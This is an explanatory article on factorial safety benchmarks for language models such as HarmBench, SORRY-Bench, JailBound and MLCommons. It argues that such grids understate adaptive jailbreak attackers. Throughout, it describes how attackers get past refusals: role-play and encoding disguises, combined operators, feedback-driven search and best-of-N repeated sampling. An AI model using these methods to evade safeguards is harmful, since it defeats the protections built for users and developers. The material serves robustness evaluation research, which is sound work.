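# Factorial Designs in AI Safety Evaluation and What They Miss About Adaptive Attackers

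## What is a grid-structured safety benchmark, and what is an adaptive attacker?

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to text. The companies that build these models try to stop them from helping with harmful tasks, such as planning a violent crime or finding a stranger's home address. A safety benchmark is a standard test of how well that works. Researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, decide which replies gave real help, and report the share of replies that did.

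Many safety benchmarks are grids. The rows are kinds of harm, the columns are techniques for disguising a request, and each cell has its own prompts and score. Researchers write or generate the prompts in advance, so every model gets the same ones and the scores are easy to compare. However, real attackers read the model's response and try something else, which these benchmarks don't test.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

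*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts a model's protections, or safeguards, into two groups. Model-level safeguards change the model's behaviour, mostly through training on examples of requests to refuse. System-level safeguards operate outside the model, such as a filter that checks the user's message before the model receives it or the reply before the user sees it. A product can have both, and a user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell which kind produced it.

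A jailbreak is an input meant to make the model give help that it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. Grids built on categories of harm mostly deal with jailbreaks.

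### One request in a small grid

Suppose a developer decides that its model must never reveal the secret ingredient in Mrs Hill's soup. A seed prompt is a forbidden request stated plainly, before anyone disguises it, such as "What is the secret ingredient in Mrs Hill's soup?" This example represents a privacy violation. A tester adds two more harm categories, violent crime and fraud, and writes ten seed prompts for each of the three.

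The tester then chooses three attack operators, meaning fixed techniques for rewriting a request. Role-play turns the soup question into a line in an imagined scene. Encoding puts it into Morse code. An appeal to authority attaches a claim that some official body needs the answer. Mrs Hill's secret is the target every time and only the wrapping differs. Three categories and three operators make nine cells, each cell holds ten prompts, and the model has to answer ninety in all. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

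| | Role-play | Encoding | Authority | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3% |
| Fraud | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Privacy (with the soup) | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 27% |
| Column average | 10% | 0% | 40% | 17% |

Somebody, or more often some other model, has to decide which of the ninety replies count as harmful. That is the judge. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a reply the judge counts as harmful, which Mazeika and colleagues write as

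ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the harmful behaviour, the xᵢ are the N prompts that aim at it, f is the model under test, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The same count over the whole table gives 15 out of 90, or 17 per cent.

The zeros in the "Encoding" column may reflect inability rather than refusal, since a model that cannot read Morse code would also score zero. This happened in *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), where most of the models tested answered encoded requests with nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal.

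The other figures depend on the judge's standard. HarmBench is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill, so it counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful attack even if the answer is wrong. SORRY-Bench requires "substantial content" that directly helps with the task. If the model names fennel when the real ingredient is nutmeg, the attack succeeds under the HarmBench rule, but a judge following the SORRY-Bench rule might or might not count it as a success.

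### From HarmBench to three-way grids

Before HarmBench, researchers who invented an automated attack tended to test it on their own requests and settings. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine such set-ups. They also found that changing only the maximum reply length could shift the success rate by up to 30 per cent under the keyword-matching judges then in use. HarmBench keeps the reply length, judges and requests constant. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image, in seven subject categories that include cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons. The behaviours are also sorted into four functional types: bare requests, requests with a background document, requests with an image, and copyright. The team ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and found no attack that worked well on every model and no model that held up well against every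 attack.

HarmBench is only partly a fixed test, because some of its 18 methods, such as GCG, run a search against the model under test and so produce different prompts for different models. These searches take a lot of computing time. Nasr and colleagues complained that by 2025, people testing a defence commonly reused fixed collections of prompts that had worked on some earlier model, instead of running a new search.

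SORRY-Bench, which appeared a few months after HarmBench, is closer to the textbook grid. Xie and colleagues designed it to correct an imbalance across ten earlier datasets, where requests about fraud were nearly three times as common as requests about self-harm, so averages mostly reflected the popular topics. They drew up 44 categories with ten seed prompts each, 440 in all, then rewrote every seed with 20 operators (writing styles, persuasion techniques, ciphers, translations), which added 8,800 prompts. GPT-4o complied with 30 per cent of the plain requests, about 90 per cent of those with a logical appeal, and about 10 per cent of those in Morse code. Because of cost, the team tested 56 models on the plain requests but only eight on the rewritten ones.

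*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor, the application domain of a request, such as healthcare, finance or education. With 12 risk categories, 10 domains and 9 attack types, the full grid would have 1,080 combinations. The team evaluated a fixed subset of 169 that it considered valid. They trained a language model to write the prompts from a plain malicious request and a combination of the three factors. The collection holds 26,554 prompts, but a normal run uses only 169, one for each combination, so a single cell can score only 0 or 100 per cent. Averages over many cells may still be informative, but one run gives almost no evidence about any particular cell.

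In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat the defence and the judge as factors in their own right. Their framework has 342 requests in 12 risk categories, 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges, and they tested 14 models. Crossing every attack with every defence and every judge would take 10,469 combinations for each model. They instead crossed attacks with judges and, separately, attacks with defences, both on one small open model, Vicuna-7B.

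The slice with the judges is the more troubling of the two. One of the attacks, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly in response to the target's replies. Its success rate ranged from 2 per cent to 98 per cent, depending on which judge scored the outcomes. Some of that spread comes from crude judges, such as one that only checks how a reply begins, but an attack success rate still means little unless we know which judge was used.

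### What makes an attacker adaptive

A static attack is one the attacker chooses without seeing how the tested model responds. All ninety prompts in the soup grid are static. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on the defence's design or the model's responses. Researchers use "adaptive" for at least three different activities, and a test may allow one but exclude the others.

In the oldest of these senses, the attacker designs an attack around a known defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, defines an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence has been fully specified and that exploits the specification. Suppose Mrs Hill's protectors announce a filter that blocks any reply containing the name of a herb. An attacker who has read the announcement will look for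 a form of answer that names no herbs, and can plan this without messaging the model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) argues that nobody can automate this work, because every defence needs its own tuning.

An attacker can also learn from feedback on queries, which requires no knowledge of the defence. The attacker sends a prompt, reads the reply and revises. If the model refuses the role-play version of the soup question but reveals that the ingredient is a spice, the next prompt can build on that. Nasr and colleagues describe the process as a four-step loop: propose candidate prompts, score how well they worked, select the promising ones, and update whatever produced them. A person can run this loop by hand, or it can be automated with a search algorithm or a second language model that learns from the scores.

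An adaptive attacker can also invent new attacks, whereas every operator in a grid comes from a list drawn up beforehand. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses known classes of attack and develops no new ones. Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans still get past defences by creative trial and error where automated methods have failed. An attacker can also combine operators into a composite attack, for which most grids have no cell. JailBound does include a "compositional" attack type, but that one label covers a very large number of possible combinations.

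Novel attacks are easy to confuse with adaptive ones. A new disguise is static if its inventor sends it unchanged to every model, and adaptive only if the inventor devised it in response to the model's replies or the defence's design. A test with a fixed list of operators misses a new disguise in both cases.

In practice, attackers mix all of this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues used human contestants as well as algorithms and got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The searches in HarmBench use feedback but are generic. Nasr and colleagues object to evaluations that reuse such algorithms from earlier work without adapting them to the defence being tested.

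### Access and the query budget

How far an attacker can adapt depends on what they can see and how often they can try. A threat model describes these conditions in terms of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the United States standards institute NIST, is organised in much the same way. According to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process.

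With white-box access, the attacker can use the model's parameters, internal states and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access into services that return a probability for each possible next piece of text and services that return only the finished reply. The probabilities give the attacker more feedback, since they can show that the model came close to answering a request it refused, which the words "I can't help with that" don't reveal.

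The query budget is the number of times the attacker may query the model. In a static grid, each prompt gets one try. GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one string of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, reasoning that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That is a sensible way to test whether a defence works at all, but a test with a small query budget may better suit a company that suspends accounts after a few dozen suspicious messages.

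### Level, ranking and location

Whether a grid score predicts robustness is three separate questions, and a grid could do well on one and badly on the other two.

One question is whether the grid's score predicts how often an adaptive attacker will succeed. *JailBound* allows a direct comparison. Against Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the grid's prompts succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time. After Wu and colleagues optimised the prompts against the same model, with white-box access, the success rate was 71.6 per cent. In a second comparison, with more closely matched settings, it rose from 18.3 to 64.5 per cent. Somebody deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know this rate, and the grid's figure would have been far too low for an attacker with white-box access.

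A customer choosing between two models may need only their ranking. Suppose the attacks in a grid succeed 5 per cent of the time against model A and 15 per cent against model B, while adaptive attackers succeed 60 per cent of the time against A and 90 per cent against B. The grid's rates are far below the adaptive attackers' rates for both models, but a customer who used the grid to pick A still chose the safer model. If adaptive attackers instead succeed 90 per cent of the time against A and 60 per cent against B, the same grid results would lead the customer to choose the weaker model.

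A developer who has to repair a model needs to know whether the grid's weak cells show where an adaptive attacker will succeed. Based on the soup table, the developer would start with the cell in the privacy row and the authority column, where seven in ten attacks succeeded. Adaptive attackers may use that combination too. But if most of them get help with fraud, through an operator that is not in the table, the developer will make repairs in the wrong place, even if the grid ranked the models correctly.

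## What does a factorial design measure, and what have safety grids found?

The soup table is a small factorial experiment because it varies two factors, harm category and attack operator, and has a measurement for every combination. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed such experiments at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, and explained them in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). A researcher who varies fertiliser alone, and then watering alone, can't learn whether fertiliser works better on wet ground. Varying both together shows this, and every plot gives evidence about both factors.

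### Main effects and interactions

Four cells of the soup table are enough for the arithmetic. Each holds ten prompts, and the numbers are still invented.

| | Role-play | Authority | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Privacy | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Column average | 15% | 55% | 35% |

A factor's main effect is the change in the result when that factor changes, averaged over all levels of the other factors. Switching from role-play to an appeal to authority adds 20 points to the attack success rate for fraud and 60 points for privacy, so the main effect of the operator is their average, 40 points. The main effect of the category, calculated the same way, is 10 points.

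An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Authority helps the attacker much more with privacy than with fraud, and the two increases differ by 40 points. Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, follow a common convention and halve that difference, which puts interactions on the same scale as main effects:

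main effect of operator = ½ [(70 − 10) + (40 − 20)] = 40 points

interaction = ½ [(70 − 10) − (40 − 20)] = 20 points

If the interaction were zero, the row and column averages would be enough to calculate every cell. Here, that calculation gives 60 per cent for privacy with authority and 20 per cent for privacy with role-play, but the real figures are 70 and 10. A developer who saw only the column averages would conclude that authority is 40 points worse than role-play, which is wrong for both categories.

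Each of these estimates uses all forty prompts, which makes factorial experiments efficient. Still, with only forty prompts, each estimate has a standard error of about 13 points if the prompts are independent, so the main effect of 40 points is clear but the interaction of 20 could be chance.

Most safety grids treat every operator as a level of the same factor, so they have no cells for attacks that combine operators. Adding more prompts to these grids would not show how two operators interact. To measure interactions, each operator would have to be a separate factor, either present or absent. SORRY-Bench has 20 operators, which would make 1,048,576 combinations for every harm category.

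### Fractional designs and aliasing

A design with a million cells is too large to run in full, so researchers often run a planned subset, called a fractional factorial design. The statistician David Finney introduced these designs in 1945. In a fractional design, some effects are aliased, meaning that researchers cannot separate them using the subset's results alone.

Suppose the tester adds language as a third factor, with English and Spanish as its levels. The full design now has eight cells, but the tester can afford only four and picks a standard half:

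| Category | Operator | Language | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Role-play | Spanish | 20% |
| Fraud | Authority | English | 40% |
| Privacy | Role-play | English | 10% |
| Privacy | Authority | Spanish | 70% |

Suppose language makes no difference, so the rates are the same as before. The Spanish cells average 45 per cent and the English cells 25 per cent, so the tester reports that Spanish adds 20 points, but the difference is due to the interaction between category and operator. Pashley and Bind give the general rule for this half-design, which is that the estimate for the third factor has the expected value τ(3) + τ(12), where τ(3) is that factor's main effect and τ(12) is the interaction of the other two. More prompts in each cell would make the estimate of this sum more precise but would not separate the two effects.

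Statisticians accept aliasing when they expect the interactions to be small. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) notes that researchers with little prior knowledge commonly assume low-order effects matter more than high-order ones. Accepting aliasing on that basis is fairly safe with many factors. For example, half of a six-factor design can alias each main effect only with the joint interaction of the other five. With three factors, though, half the design aliases main effects with two-way interactions, which may well be large.

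Cells left empty by accident cause a similar problem. Pashley and Bind show that in an eight-cell design with one empty cell, one natural estimate of a main effect also includes a third of each of three interactions. The usual output of regression software does not make this obvious.

JailBound, the three-way grid, has a much larger gap in its coverage. Describing the overall average, main effects and two-way interactions of its full grid takes 288 independent numbers. The fixed subset has only 169 combinations, so no analysis of it can separate all those effects.

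### The MLCommons benchmark, from v0.5 to v1.0

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains AI benchmarks, has built a safety grid and published an unusually frank account of its errors. For v0.5, released in October 2025, MLCommons tested text models on 1,200 public prompts in twelve harm categories as a baseline, then applied jailbreaks that were already widely known. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received lower safety grades under attack and that the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. Version 0.7, in February 2026, classified attacks by how they work but tested no models.

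Version 1.0, which Maple and colleagues published in October 2026, has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven harm categories. The team ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. They ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had answered safely, and two reviewers chose 24 from the top 75 in each category. Most of the seeds are therefore requests that models usually handle safely when asked plainly, which leaves room for an attack to increase unsafe replies.

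The team then rewrote the seeds with twelve operators. For each operator they had tried various settings on about 15 other prompts and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. That makes these attacks stronger than a random sample from the literature, but nobody adjusted them in response to the models' replies during the test. The team dropped one operator because of a problem with the judge, so the results cover eleven.

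All eight models have open weights, so anyone can download them. Three are small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five are large (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). The judge, a group of language models, gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. In nine categories, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the usable-help score counts.

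The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

where NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of replies that the judge counts as safe. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent on the plain seeds to 18.65 per cent under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. In factorial terms, this is the main effect of attacking at all, averaged over every operator, category and model.

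| Harm category | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
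| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The gaps differ from row to row, so harm category and attack interact. Maple and colleagues attribute this to models refusing plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, which leaves an attack more refusal to remove in those categories. However, each baseline rests on only 192 replies (24 seeds across eight models), and the figure for violent crimes comes from three unsafe replies. The one negative gap in the table, for sexual content, could be chance, because the standard error of its baseline is about three percentage points even if all 192 replies are independent.

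The average also combines two groups of models with very different results. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so for all eight to average 7.57, the five large ones must average roughly zero. The overall average therefore describes neither group and is a poor guide to how a large model will behave.

The gap fell from 19.8 points in v0.5 to 7.57 in v1.0, but MLCommons changed the models, seeds, operators and judge between the two versions, so the effects of the four changes are aliased. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as an improvement in safety.

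Role-play and templates had the highest average rate of unsafe replies of any attack type, at 35.7 per cent. Wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, followed at 32.8 per cent. Encoding tricks, direct orders to override the rules, and two kinds of small changes to the text had rates between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent. The rate for encoding tricks may be low partly because models could not decode the request, as with the Morse code in SORRY-Bench.

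### Did every seed meet every attack?

If every seed were combined with every operator and run on every model, each harm category would have 24 × 11 × 8 = 2,112 replies to attacked prompts. Maple and colleagues never say that they ran every combination. They write that each seed has "one or more" attacked forms, and they withhold which seed got which attack. When an operator produced a broken prompt, they replaced it with a prompt from another operator of the same type.

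The published percentages fit a full crossing of seeds and operators. Six of the eleven attacked rates match whole numbers of replies out of 2,112, and the other five match whole numbers out of 2,109 to 2,111. The team also says that one operator supplied roughly an eleventh of a model's attacked replies. The grid therefore probably had all or nearly all of its prompts, but because of the replacements, some seeds may never have been paired with some operators. These gaps would matter little for comparisons between attack types and more for comparisons between individual operators, which MLCommons doesn't publish. It also doesn't publish results for each combination of harm category and attack type, only the averages for each category and each attack type.

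### Three models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacked prompts than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot tell which is right. The model may have failed to understand the disguised request, or it may have detected the disguise and refused because of it. The judge may also have failed to decode a disguised reply and marked it safe. Small gaps could also be due to chance, since one model's baseline is based on 264 replies and has a standard error of about two points.

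A model that refuses because of the disguise has some real protection, but it may also refuse harmless requests. For example, a model that refuses everything in Morse code would refuse a request for a bread recipe. A tester could check for this by adding harmfulness as a factor and applying the same operators to harmless and harmful requests. A model that cannot read the disguise would answer neither properly, one that reacts to the disguise would refuse both, and one that recognises the harm would refuse only the harmful requests. MLCommons says it may test separately for refusals that the disguise triggers.

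### The judge's mistakes

To check the judge, the MLCommons team had people label 859 replies, which came from 15 seeds, 10 operators and 12 models. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of the replies, and one person labelled the rest. The nine reviewers' reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two underlying scales. Compared with the human labels, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones.

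These error rates cannot have held throughout the main run. If they had, a model whose true share of unsafe replies was p would have scored

observed rate = 0.836p + 0.379(1 − p) = 0.379 + 0.457p

and even a perfectly safe model would have scored 37.9 per cent. Yet Maple and colleagues report 18.65 per cent under attack and 11.08 per cent on plain prompts. If the judge missed unsafe replies at the measured rate, its false-alarm rate under attack was at most 18.65 per cent, and it reached that only if every alarm was false. On plain requests about violent crime it was at most 1.56 per cent.

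A likely reason is that the two sets contained different mixes of replies. For example, a judge might never flag a flat refusal but flag 40 per cent of the safe replies that engage with the request. Its false-alarm rate would be 38 per cent if 95 per cent of the safe replies engaged, and 4 per cent if only 10 per cent did. The calibration set may have had fewer flat refusals than the main run.

The Resilience Gap is hard to interpret when the judge's error rate shifts with the mix of replies. If the judge made the same errors on plain and attacked prompts, the measured gap would be smaller than the true gap but have the same sign. But an attacked prompt can produce a story, code or a cipher, and the MLCommons team say that such replies are harder to judge. If the false-alarm rate under attack was 10 per cent, for example, the true share of unsafe replies about violent crime was about 9 per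 cent rather than the measured 16.67 per cent. The actual rate is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point gap is real.

MLCommons also grades models by dividing each one's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, partly in the hope that shared errors will cancel. False alarms don't cancel in a ratio. If two models had true unsafe rates of 2 and 20 per cent, a tenfold difference, then a false-alarm rate of only 5 per cent and the measured rate of misses would give them scores of 6.6 and 20.7 per cent, about a threefold difference. The ranking would still be correct, but the scores would greatly understate how much safer the first model is.

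### Interactions in two experiments from 2026

Measuring how large interactions are requires experiments that cross their factors properly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines whether safety scores hold up when a model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that directs the model's work, for instance by splitting a task among several calls or having a second copy criticise the answer. The design crosses six models, four set-ups (the bare model and three scaffolds) and four benchmarks, though one model has no usable data on one benchmark. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the refusal of harmless requests, but not jailbreaks.

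From 60,112 scored replies, Gringras calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains:

| Source of variation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |

Most of the remainder is variation between single replies within a cell. The large share for benchmarks mainly reflects that some tests are harder than others or are scored differently. The other rows matter more to someone choosing a model and a scaffold. In those rows, the interactions total 3.9 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the two main effects.

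Shares this small can still hide large differences between models. One of the scaffolds, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call and merges the answers. Averaged over models, it changed the sycophancy score by an insignificant 0.4 points, but on the same questions Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Some of map-reduce's effect is a measurement artifact, because the splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options before the question reached the separate calls, but a buyer who relied on the average would still be wrong about both models.

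Gringras also estimated how well a model's overall score would generalize to other scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The result was 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. With only five models in the calculation, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether a single overall score is nearly worthless or quite good. Identifying refusals with a simple keyword test would have changed four of five exploratory findings, sometimes reversing them.

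The second experiment does involve jailbreaks. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, took 363 harmful scenarios and put each to four models in English and in Mexican Spanish, with and without an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the replies in that language, which gave 52,272 ratings. An attack counted as successful if the rater found the reply even mildly harmful. Two of the models make a real two-by-two table:

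| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Switching from English to Spanish lowers the attack success rate by 18.5 percentage points for Pixtral and raises it by 4.4 for Qwen. The main effects are a drop of about 7 points for language and a difference of about 8 for model, and the interaction is about 11. Attacks succeed more often against Pixtral in English but against Qwen in Spanish, so anyone who chose between them using only English tests would pick the less safe model for Mexican users. These two models show the sharpest contrast. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack success rate was about 11 per cent in both languages.

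The Spanish raters may have been more lenient than the English ones, and the design can't separate any such difference from the main effect of language. But if leniency lowered both models' rates by the same number of points, it would cancel out of the interaction, so Ford and colleagues are right to put more weight on the reversal than on the overall drop.

Their results on attack techniques are less reliable. Role-play was the most effective of the six main techniques overall, but its effectiveness fell the most in Spanish, where the odds of success were 0.45 times those in English. However, each scenario used only one technique, with role-play in 127 scenarios and added noise or distractions in 33. If the prompt writers tended to choose role-play for easier requests, it would look more effective than it is. SORRY-Bench avoids this problem by applying every operator to every seed.

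The wording of the individual prompt mattered more than the choice of model. In Ford and colleagues' statistical model, a prompt one standard deviation more effective than average had nearly six times the odds of success. Two grids with the same categories and operators but different seeds could therefore give quite different scores.

### What a grid does well

Fixed prompts allow a controlled comparison. MLCommons sends each model the same seed prompt, plain and disguised, with the same settings, so any difference between the two results must come from the disguise, the judge or random variation. A human attacker who improvised would send different prompts to different models, and a model might do well only because its attacker performed worse than usual.

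A grid also helps developers decide what to work on first. The figure was 35.7 per cent for role-play and templates and 12 to 15 per cent for encoding, override and small-change attacks, which suggests that a developer could start with role-play and templates. The individual cells would give better guidance than these averages if each contained enough prompts.

The third use is regression testing, a software engineering term for rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. It depends on keeping everything else the same. Ford and colleagues reused scenarios from an earlier study of the previous generation of models, and report that the success rate for the Pixtral family fell from 62.4 to 41.2 per cent. But the earlier study was only in English, and 41.2 per cent is an average over two languages. In English alone the rate fell to 50.5 per cent, an improvement of 12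 points instead of 21. For OpenAI's models, the reported fall was from 19.2 to 14.7 per cent, but in English the rate fell only to 18.1. This correction is possible only because both studies used the same English prompts.

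## Why does a low average not rule out a strong attack?

An average over a grid's cells gives every attack equal weight. For example, MLCommons reports that 18.65 per cent of replies under attack were unsafe, which is the rate for an attacker who uses all eleven operators equally often, whether or not they work. A real attacker would drop the ones that fail and use the best attack they can find, and its success rate may be far above the average.

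### Two models and a hundred variants

Suppose a tester tries 100 variants of an attack on two models (the numbers are invented). Model A gives harmful help 1 per cent of the time for 98 of the variants and 60 per cent of the time for the other two. Model B gives harmful help 3 per cent of the time for every variant. The averages are:

A: (98 × 1 + 2 × 60) / 100 = 2.18 per cent

B: 3 per cent

Model A looks safer. It also looks safer against an attacker who makes fifty tries and picks a variant at random each time. The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that all fifty tries fail:

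A: 1 − (1 − 0.0218)^50 ≈ 67 per cent

B: 1 − (1 − 0.03)^50 ≈ 78 per cent

The ranking of A and B reverses when the attacker reuses what worked. The first success against A comes from one of the two strong variants 55 per cent of the time, and otherwise from a weak variant that succeeded by chance. The attacker can usually tell which by trying the same variant four more times, because a strong variant fails all four tries only 3 per cent of the time and a weak one 96 per cent. Once the attacker has a strong variant, they succeed against A 60 per cent of the time. Against B, reusing a successful variant doesn't help, so the rate stays at 3 per cent.

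The attacker needs only 200 queries to go through the whole list twice, which gives a 97 per cent chance that a strong variant succeeds at least once. If the attacker then tries 100 new harmful requests once each, they could expect about 60 harmful answers from A and three from B. This assumes that the strong variants work equally well on other requests, like a universal jailbreak, which is a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

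A grid could reveal the problem with A. With ten prompts per variant, the two strong ones would each score about six out of ten and stand out from the rest. But publishing only the average would hide them, and testing only 30 of the 100 variants would miss both about half the time.

Reporting the highest score instead of the average creates another problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. With ten prompts per variant, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of B's variants succeeds two or more times and so scores at least 20 per cent, although its true rate is 3 per cent. To find out whether a high score is real, the tester has to run that variant again on new prompts.

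### A combination that has no cell

In the first example the strong attacks were on the tester's list. In this one, the strong attack is a combination of three operators that are weak separately:

| Operators used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Role-play, encoding or authority alone | 2% |
| Any two of them | 2% |
| All three | 90% |

A grid that tested the operators singly and in pairs would give 2 per cent in every column. The attack shows up only when all three are tested together.

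A fractional design can also miss the strong attack. One standard half of the eight-cell design contains the cell with no operators and the three pairs. All four score 2 per cent, so a tester who ran only this half would conclude that none of the operators matters. In the full design, each operator's main effect and the interaction between the other two are both 22 points, but this half aliases them with opposite signs, so they cancel out. The other half contains the three single operators and the triple, which scores 90 per cent. There the two effects add up, so each operator appears to add 44 points.

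An evaluator can easily test all eight cells, but SORRY-Bench's 20 operators make 1,140 possible triples, and applying each one to all 440 seed prompts would take 501,600 prompts. An attacker with a single request could try every triple on it once with 1,140 queries.

### How repeated tries add up

An attacker can also succeed by trying many times. If each try has the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 tries and over 99 per cent after 500.

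For a given average success rate, repeated tries get harmful answers to fewer requests when the rate varies between requests. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests with an average success rate of 10 per cent per try. If every request has that rate, ten tries at each will get harmful answers to about 65 of them. If instead ten requests always succeed and ninety never do, ten tries at each will get answers to only ten requests, and so will a thousand. To predict how the total rises with more tries, the tester needs to know how many requests have a success rate close to zero.

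Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this from a small number of tries. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A smaller α puts more requests near zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

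share of requests not yet broken after N tries ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. Each doubling of the number of tries therefore multiplies the unbroken share by 2^(−α). With α at 1, the share halves. With α at 0.16, it falls by only about a tenth.

In practice the tester makes n tries at each request, records the share of requests broken by then, ASR@n, and extrapolates:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

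If 60 per cent of requests have broken after 100 tries and α is 0.5, for example, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 87 per cent. Feng and colleagues also turn the formula round to get Budget@τ, the number of tries needed to break a share τ of the requests:

Budget@τ = n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

In the same example, Budget@90% is 1,600 tries. (One passage of the paper says that risk grows quickly when α is small, but the formula implies the opposite.)

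The method was tested on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, and each request was attempted 10,000 times to establish the true success rates. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that puts each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. The simpler method wrongly assigns a success rate of zero to any request that no try has yet broken. A request with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of resisting all of 100 tries but less than a 1 per cent chance of resisting all of 1,000.

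The number of tries can also change which attack is best. One attack, ADV-LLM, uses a trained model to write text that it adds to the request. Another changes letters and capitals at random. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first try, but by the fifteenth try the random changes had succeeded on more requests. After 1,000 tries, under the HarmBench judge, the random changes had succeeded on 93 per cent of requests and ADV-LLM on 75 per cent. A grid that gives each prompt one try would rank ADV-LLM higher, even though the random changes work better for a persistent attacker.

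The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. It implies that every request eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues describe a version in which some requests never break, but a hundred tries aren't enough to tell a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in a million tries.

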